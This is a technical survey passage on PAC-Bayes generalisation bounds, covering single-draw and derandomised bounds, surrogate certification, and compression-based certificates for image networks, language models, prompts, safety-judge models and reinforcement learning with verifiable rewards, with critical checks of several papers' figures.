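A disintegrated bound covers one network drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and a single draw w from ρ,

kl( L̂(w) ‖ L(w) ) ≤ ( log( ρ(w)/π(w) ) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The bound for a single draw of the weights replaces the KL divergence with the quantity it averages, the log-ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the drawn weights. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* restates the general theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues from which this bound follows.

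The proof is shorter than for the ordinary bound. Consider the random quantity

( π(w)/ρ(w) )·exp( n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) ).

Averaging over draws from ρ cancels ρ and leaves an average over the prior. Averaged over training sets, this quantity is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality and taking logarithms then gives the result, without a change of measure.

The log-ratio varies from draw to draw, which the paper lists as a drawback. For two Gaussians with the same variance, its mean is the KL divergence and its standard deviation is √(2·KL). Dziugaite and Roy's network with 600 hidden units has a divergence of 5,144 nats, so the standard deviation would be about 101 nats, which changes the right-hand side by only 0.002. A typical draw from that posterior would get a certificate of about 0.158, slightly better than the 0.161 for the randomised network, because we can compute the training error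 of one network exactly and need no sampling correction. The variation matters more when the divergence is only a few nats, or when an optimiser has to follow a gradient estimated from single draws.

Other disintegrated bounds use the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and does not depend on the weights drawn. However, it is larger than the KL divergence, and for Gaussians with equal variances, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice as large.

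The user must fix ρ before drawing the weights. Someone who draws ten networks and keeps the best should replace δ with δ/10 in the bound. The failure probability covers unlucky draws of the weights as well as unlucky training sets, so a network can violate its bound even when the training set is representative.

The same paper extends the method to posteriors proportional to exp(−μ(w)), where μ can be any measure of complexity computed from the weights and the training data. The normalising constant of such a posterior is usually out of reach. A second draw w′, this time from the prior, avoids it: apart from a small confidence term, the log-ratio is at most

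μ(w′) − μ(w) + log( π(w′)/π(w) ).

The resulting bound can be loose. Suppose the prior is uniform over a bounded set of weights, and μ is n times the training error. With ten classes, w′ has an error of about 0.9, so a network without training errors gets a bound of about 0.59. A prior trained on separate data reduces the gap between the two training errors. The experiments also draw the weights using noisy gradient descent, which reaches the intended distribution only in the limit, so the certificates are approximate.

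With a disintegrated bound, the deployed network's weights include a fixed sample of the noise. This noise can greatly reduce accuracy when the prior is data-free, as in García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments. It does little harm when the prior is trained on part of the data, so a single draw is a rigorous way to certify one network and takes little compute.

### A smoothness penalty for the mean network

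Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the centre m directly. Adding and subtracting the average losses in the bound for unbounded losses gives

L(m) ≤ L̂(m) + Ω + ( KL(ρ‖π) + C(λ,π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ,

where Ω = ( L(m) − L(ρ) ) − ( L̂(m) − L̂(ρ) ).

Ω is the difference between how much the noise changes the expected loss on fresh examples and how much it changes the average loss on the training examples. For an m fixed in advance, Ω would be close to zero. Since m depends on the training examples, the proof has to bound Ω for all centres m within distance R of zero at once. It uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs attached to the training examples.

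Suppose the loss is g-Lipschitz in the scores and its gradient is b-Lipschitz. With explicit constants, Ω is then at most

2√π·(Rs/√n)·√( b²J + g²S ) + 8s²M·√( 2 log(8/δ)/n ).

J grows with the fourth power of the scores' first derivatives with respect to the weights, and S grows with the square of their second derivatives. The term s²M limits the effect of the noise on any one example. J and S bound averages over the noise, and these bounds must hold for every centre within distance R. The penalty therefore depends on how flat the network's outputs are around m. Reducing the noise lowers the penalty but raises the KL divergence.

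All of these terms vanish as n grows with everything else fixed. Another derandomised margin bound, by Banerjee and colleagues, has a term for the probability that noise overturns a margin, and this term does not vanish. The direct argument for convex losses has a similar weakness, because its bound contains L̂(ρ) instead of L̂(m), and more data does not remove the difference between them.

The loss may be unbounded. If the vector entering the last layer has length at most r, Hoeffding's lemma limits C using only the last layer's weights, as it did for a normalised hidden layer, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues choose

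λ = √n / ( r·g·σ·√(p + 1) )

for a last layer with p weights. This keeps C below half a nat, but λ becomes very small. For cross-entropy with 512 hidden units, ten classes, r = √512, σ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, λ is about 2, and every nat of KL divergence adds 0.5 to the bound. They recommend the version for bounded losses whenever both apply, except for very small weights in few dimensions.

The method requires scores that are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks, and a smooth loss, which excludes the error rate. In their MNIST experiments, Lemire Paquin and colleagues use a sum of sigmoid functions as the loss. This sum is never below the error rate but can reach 18 with ten classes.

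Those experiments compare the new bound with a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj on networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Both bounds equal 1 at the true sample size, so the experiments calculate them as if there were 6 billion examples, or 100 billion when the width varies. They also replace the largest possible J and S with the largest values seen during training. The results therefore show only how the bounds grow. At a learning rate of 0.01, doubling the width raised the margin bound by about 69% and the smoothness bound by about 21%, while the test error fell slightly. At a learning rate of 0.05, the increases were closer, at 37% and 30%.

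The derivatives were more useful as a training penalty. Adding a simplified version of the term with J and S to the objective raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of an eight-layer network, trained with batches of 4,096 images, from 78.8% to 81.5%. The network's layers used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input. The penalty helped only when computed for the weights after this rescaling, or for weights normalised layer by layer. This is evidence that flatness of the outputs helps, but the simplified penalty provides no guarantee. For now, the bound suits theoretical work and small smooth models such as linear classifiers.

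### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues leave the trained network (the target) unchanged and certify a second network, the surrogate. Whenever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement between the surrogate and the target requires no labels. If both networks are fixed before m fresh inputs are drawn, the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. The surrogate needs its own certificate, which can come from any valid method. Its training may use the target's predictions on the training set, and the target can have any architecture and training procedure.

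They tested a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a confidence of 99%.

| Surrogate | MNIST bound | CIFAR-10 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, certified on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Measured test error of the target* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

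The best surrogate in both columns relies on what is effectively a held-out test. The PAC-Bayes certificates also depend mostly on held-out data, because their priors were learned from only part of the training set (20% on MNIST and 60% or 70% on CIFAR-10) and their KL divergences were below 5 nats.

When a surrogate is less accurate than its target, its extra errors count twice in the sum of its error rate and its rate of disagreement with the target. This sum is at least twice the surrogate's error rate, minus the target's. For the PAC-Bayes surrogate on CIFAR-10, which has a test error of 11.3%, the sum is at least 16.8%, however many unlabelled images are available.

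For other losses, the method compares the two networks' predicted probabilities. This works for losses that change slowly with those probabilities. Cross-entropy changes so fast near a probability of zero that the bound becomes vacuous, so Bazinet and colleagues use labelled examples instead.

A union bound over the possible surrogates allows the surrogate to train on the unlabelled data as well. For two language models that classified product reviews as positive or negative, this approach gave bounds of 0.059 (DistilBERT) and 0.152 (GPT-2), on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. Their test losses were 0.012 and 0.010.

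Disagreement between a network and a modified version of it can also bound how much the modification raises the error rate when neither version has a certificate. Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of these two models in 4 bits, and the best versions had error rates at most about 2 percentage points above those of the originals.

If the examples used to measure disagreement had labels, it would be better to test the target network on them directly. About 10,000 labelled examples would give bounds of roughly 0.7% on MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The surrogate is useful when new inputs are plentiful, labels are expensive, and training has already used all the available labelled data.

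## Bounds for models with millions to billions of weights

The network with Dziugaite and Roy's best bound had a KL divergence of 0.011 nats per weight. At the same rate, a language model with 7 billion weights would have a KL divergence of 77 million nats. With 50,000 training examples, that is about 1,500 nats per example, and the square-root bound is vacuous at 2 or more.

A total KL divergence of 5,000 nats would allow an average of 0.0000007 nats per weight. If the prior and posterior have the same variance, training could then move a typical weight by about 0.0012 standard deviations of the noise. A 1% error in the prior variance would by itself add about 173,000 nats.

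One solution is to freeze most of the weights and put the Gaussian prior on the few numbers that training changes, as Kim and colleagues did with their mixing weights. The other is to store the trained network in a short file and use a prior that gives shorter files higher probability. Nearly all the non-vacuous bounds below rely on short files.

### The KL divergence of a single network

Rounding the weights to a fixed set of values leaves finitely many possible networks, so a prior can give each one a positive probability. If the posterior puts all its probability on one network h, the average in the definition of the KL divergence has a single term:

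KL(ρ‖π) = log( 1/π(h) ).

A code supplies the prior. Suppose a fixed decoder turns binary strings into networks, and no valid string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then states that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(h)) over all networks is at most 1, where ℓ(h) is the length in bits of the string for h. We can therefore set π(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) and assign any leftover probability to a dummy network. This gives

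KL(ρ‖π) = ℓ(h) log 2,

which is the code length in nats. A network that fits in 1,000 bits has a KL divergence of 693 nats, however many weights the decoder produces from those bits.

Papers often start from the Solomonoff prior, which uses the length of the shortest program that outputs the network. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any actual file gives an upper limit on it. An ordinary compressed file doesn't mark its own end, so the code must also include the file's length. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a standard code for whole numbers, the Elias delta code, which adds

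⌊log₂ b⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ b⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits to a file of b bits. An 80-bit file becomes 91 bits, or 63 nats.

With a single network as the posterior, the certificate applies to the deployed network itself and needs no sampling correction. The bound is McAllester's from 1998, with probabilities set by code lengths instead of by hand. Its confidence term is log(1/δ), which is smaller than the usual log(2√n/δ), because a union bound can apply a binary-kl inequality to each network h with failure probability δπ(h).

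When a Gaussian posterior's standard deviation s is much smaller than the prior's σ, the variance mismatch adds about log(σ/s) − 1/2 nats per weight to the KL divergence. This is close to the number of nats needed to write the weight down to a precision of s. Both methods need fewer nats when the network still performs well with imprecise weights.

### From training to a certificate

Before seeing the data, the user fixes the decoder, including the starting weights and the rules for unpacking a file. The rest takes four steps.

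1. Train only a few numbers. One method sets w = w₀ + Pv, where P is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than rows, and trains only v. Another, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a product BA of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. TinyLoRA builds each update from fixed random matrices and can train as little as one number.

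2. Quantise these numbers by rounding each to one of a few levels.

3. Encode the result. Arithmetic coding gives common levels shorter codes. The file must also contain the levels themselves, and any setting that the decoder needs and the user chose with the data. Recording one choice out of M takes ⌈log₂ M⌉ bits.

4. Decode the file, measure the training error of the decoded network, and compute kl⁻¹( L̂(h), (ℓ(h) log 2 + log(1/δ))/n ).

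Using the training error from before the rounding would make the certificate invalid.

The starting weights may come from training on other data, but not on the examples used to evaluate the bound. This is hard to check for a language model trained on much of the public internet. If the model had already memorised the labels, it would need no update, so its training error and code length would both be close to zero. The bound would then be low even if the model's error on new examples were high. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their test datasets being in their models' training data, but this does not establish that the datasets are absent.

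### Compressed image networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, pruned and quantised trained networks and used the compressed size as the complexity term. They reduced the size further by allowing some noise on the remaining weights. For a MobileNet trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, the effective size was about 350 kilobytes, which is 2.0 million nats, or 1.6 per image. The bound on the error rate was 96.5%, which is narrowly non-vacuous because random guessing has an error rate of 99.9%.

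In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues trained in a random subspace from the start and adjusted the quantisation levels during training. Besides the 58.2% on CIFAR-10, they obtained bounds of 93.5% on ImageNet and 11.6% on MNIST, where Zhou and colleagues had obtained 46%. When they started from weights trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell to 35.1%, because a network that already recognises objects needs a shorter update. Work on large language models depends heavily on this effect.

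### Language models and the log loss

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its usual loss is the cross-entropy for that token, also called the log loss. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues bound this loss by mixing the model's prediction p with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

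p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V and at most 1 − α + α/V. The loss therefore lies in an interval of length

log( 1 + (1 − α)V/α ),

and mixing raises it by at most log(1/(1 − α)). With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the interval is 18.8 bits long and the loss rises by at most 0.15 bits. With α = 0.01, the figures are 22.2 and 0.0145. A larger α thus narrows the interval, and with it the margin, but raises the training loss. This is the built-in cap recommended earlier for unbounded losses.

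"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" counts each document as one example and uses its average loss per token, because the tokens in a document are not independent. The model had the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million weights, and was trained on about 8 million web pages within a random subspace of the LoRA parameters. The bound on its expected loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a uniform guess, and the bound on its next-token error rate was 96.4%.

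Counting tokens instead of documents would make n about a thousand times larger. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, a second 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues, does this validly even though the tokens in a document depend on one another. Given the preceding text, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value averages zero, and Azuma's concentration inequality for such sequences does not require independence. The paper applies this approach to models with up to 70 billion weights. However, the resulting bound is on the expected loss on new next tokens after passages already in the training set, and does not cover new documents.

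### A Gaussian prior on low-rank adapters

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, returns to the Gaussian and puts a prior with the same variance in every direction on the LoRA weights of Llama-2. For the model with 7 billion weights, rank 16 leaves q = 8.4 million trainable numbers. The theorem gives the complexity term as

O( √( ( q log(1 + D²/(qσ²)) + log(n/δ) ) / n ) ),

where D is the norm of the trained adapter weights and σ² is the prior variance. This is an order of magnitude with an unstated constant, and nobody can compute a certificate from it. The expression for the KL divergence also leaves out the posterior variance. The true divergence grows without limit as the posterior variance shrinks, so no constant makes the expression valid for every Gaussian posterior.

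The thesis gives a worked example with 2,000 documents and a complexity term of about 0.18. Because √(q/n) is 65, a term that small would require the logarithm to be about 0.000008 and the KL divergence for the whole adapter to be about 65 nats. Guo gives no measured norm or variance to support that figure.

The thesis also reports numerical bounds for three model sizes, with the loss divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that a uniform guess has a loss of 1.

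| Llama-2 model | Training loss | Bound, counting documents | Bound, counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0.847 | 1.148 | 0.918 |
| 13 billion | 0.791 | 1.117 | 0.873 |
| 70 billion | 0.724 | 1.071 | 0.822 |

These margins are far too small to come from the parameter count, so the calculation must have used some value for the KL divergence. For the smallest model, the margin of 0.30 with about 50,000 documents implies a divergence of at most about 9,000 nats, or 0.001 nats per adapter weight. That value is possible, but readers cannot check it because Guo does not list the divergence beside the bounds.

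Guo's only non-vacuous bounds, those below 1, use the number of tokens as the sample size instead of the number of documents, and Guo does not justify this given the dependence between tokens. The training losses are also odd. A normalised loss of 0.847 means 9.1 nats per token, not much better than the 10.4 nats of a uniform guess over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, and a fine-tuned model should do far better. I would not treat any of these figures as certificates.

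A KL divergence computed from the trained adapter would be easy to report. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives the formula (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/(2σ²) for a prior centred at zero with the same variance as the posterior, where the norms are Frobenius norms. It then equates this with ‖BA‖²/(2σ²), which is wrong in general. If A and B each have norm 0.1, the sum of their squared norms is 0.02, but ‖BA‖² is at most 0.0001, so the second formula understates the divergence by a factor of at least 200.

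Rates are better understood for adapters with random factors. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the loss gap scales as √(r/n) for rank r and n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound. This rate shows how much more data a higher rank needs, but does not give a numerical bound for a particular model.

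### Prompts

Rewording a prompt changes a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. A prompt is already a short string, so it needs no quantisation, and a language model can supply the prior. The KL divergence for a chosen prompt is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to it. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and, for image classification with plenty of data, obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error.

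Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this approach on hate speech detection with a few hundred labelled online comments, each counted as one independent example. Placing a description of the task before the prompt made suitable prompts more probable, reducing the KL divergence for "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 nats to 26.9. A search that minimised the bound produced "Is this hate speech?", at 17.4 nats, while a search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, at 83.3 nats.

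The best bound was 0.468 at 90% confidence, for a prompt with a training error of 0.131 and a test error of 0.112. The paper gives the number of examples as 160, but its formula then yields a bound of 0.61, and 0.468 corresponds to about 254 examples. Much of the looseness comes from the formula, the original Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, since inverting the binary kl instead gives 0.35 with 160 examples. The same error rate on 160 held-out comments would give a bound of about 0.20.

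The sample size n is a more serious problem. The bound requires n to be fixed in advance, but the search algorithm tests promising prompts on more examples, so n depends on the results. The paper also tries a prior learned from an earlier search on the same task. This prior gave a looser bound, 0.695, and is valid only if the earlier search used different comments.

### Language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, as judges that label a prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe. They used four public datasets. Each independent example is a prompt together with a fixed generator's response, except in the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where it is the prompt alone. The prior gives higher probability to fine-tuning updates that can be stored in shorter files.

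Their shortest updates come from LoRA-GT, a version of TinyLoRA where all matrices in a layer share the same trained numbers. With one number per layer, a 32-layer judge needs 32 numbers, which take 64 bits at 2 bits each. A separate 16-bit scale factor for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one 16-bit scale for the whole model. The total is 80 bits for a model with 8 billion weights, before small additions such as the random seed.

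The table shows the results for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.158 | 0.360 | 0.097 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.143 | 0.265 | 0.107 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.112 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.141 |

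On BeaverTails, the certificate is within one percentage point of the test error. Ordinary LoRA makes fewer errors on every dataset, but all its bounds are vacuous. A rank-4 adapter for a judge with only 1 billion weights takes about 2 million bits to encode, which is 4.6 nats per example even on BeaverTails.

The best level of compression depends on n. One extra percentage point of training error cancels a saving of about 13 bits for the Egida certificate in the table, and about 280 bits on BeaverTails. Rounding 36 numbers to 2 bits instead of 4 saves 72 bits, enough to offset several points of training error on Egida but only a quarter of a point on BeaverTails. This fits the experiments, in which 2 bits gave the best average certificates on the two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones.

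In Lamb and colleagues' own comparison, reserving about 10% of the two small datasets, or 1% of Aegis, was enough to make held-out bounds tighter than the certificates, although the paper presents the method as a way to avoid holding out scarce data. Holding data out also removes the need to compress. If an ordinary LoRA adapter mislabelled about 10% of 79 held-out Egida examples, its bound would be roughly 0.20, compared with the certificate of 0.36. Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound gives no information about how complexity affects generalisation. But their certificates get worse with longer files because the formula contains the file length, and the adapters with by far the longest files in the table have the lowest test errors.

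The certificates also assume that the pairs are independent. If a dataset contained 20 responses to each prompt and the judge were used on new prompts, the safe choice for n would be the number of prompts. For a dataset the size of BeaverTails, that would raise a certificate of 0.169 to about 0.20. A new generator or system prompt changes the distribution, so the user has to compute a new certificate from fresh labelled data.

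### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compute lower bounds on the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, when trained this way.

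The model samples its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. The randomness can be separated from the weights by drawing noise first, adding it to the model's score for each token, and picking the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces ordinary sampling exactly. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the usual proof applies, with each prompt as one independent example.

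Training a tiny update directly worked poorly, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a large LoRA adapter and then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it. This raised the bounds by 15% on average. The bound's complexity term depends only on the length of the student's file, regardless of earlier training. The student has 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all, each rounded to one of five levels. For mathematics, these numbers take 7,642 bits after arithmetic coding. The five levels take another 80 bits and the choice of how many levels to use takes 4, for a total of 7,726 bits, or 5,355 nats.

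The last column below follows from their formula with δ = 0.05.

| Task | Prompts | Code length (bits) | Accuracy minus bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These margins agree with the reported range of 6 to 11 points. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training, so they certify an improvement, provided the model had not already learned from the same prompts. Such earlier learning is hard to rule out because Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, after the mathematics and programming datasets became public.

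The formula is looser than necessary because Zhu and colleagues bound the noise in the sampled answers separately, which multiplies the main term by 1 + 1/√64, or 1.125. This factor disappears if a prompt and its 64 noise draws are treated as one independent example whose reward is the average over the 64 answers. To save computation, they estimate the training accuracy from 4,096 random prompts. If they also used those prompts to choose the number of levels from ten options, the sampling term needs a union bound, which loosens the overall bound by about 0.6 points.

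Most of the prompts were not used in training. Each run took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the final adapter and its student together used at most 25,600 prompts, while each dataset has at least 438,908. Testing the student on 4,096 of the unused prompts would have given a margin of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. It would also have made it possible to certify the larger adapter, which was more accurate.

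In the database task, the margin depends heavily on what counts as an independent example. The 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases, about 150 questions for each. Counting each question as an example is reasonable if users will ask about the same databases. If the model will be used on a new database, each database should count as one example, which raises the main term of the margin from about 3 points to 41.
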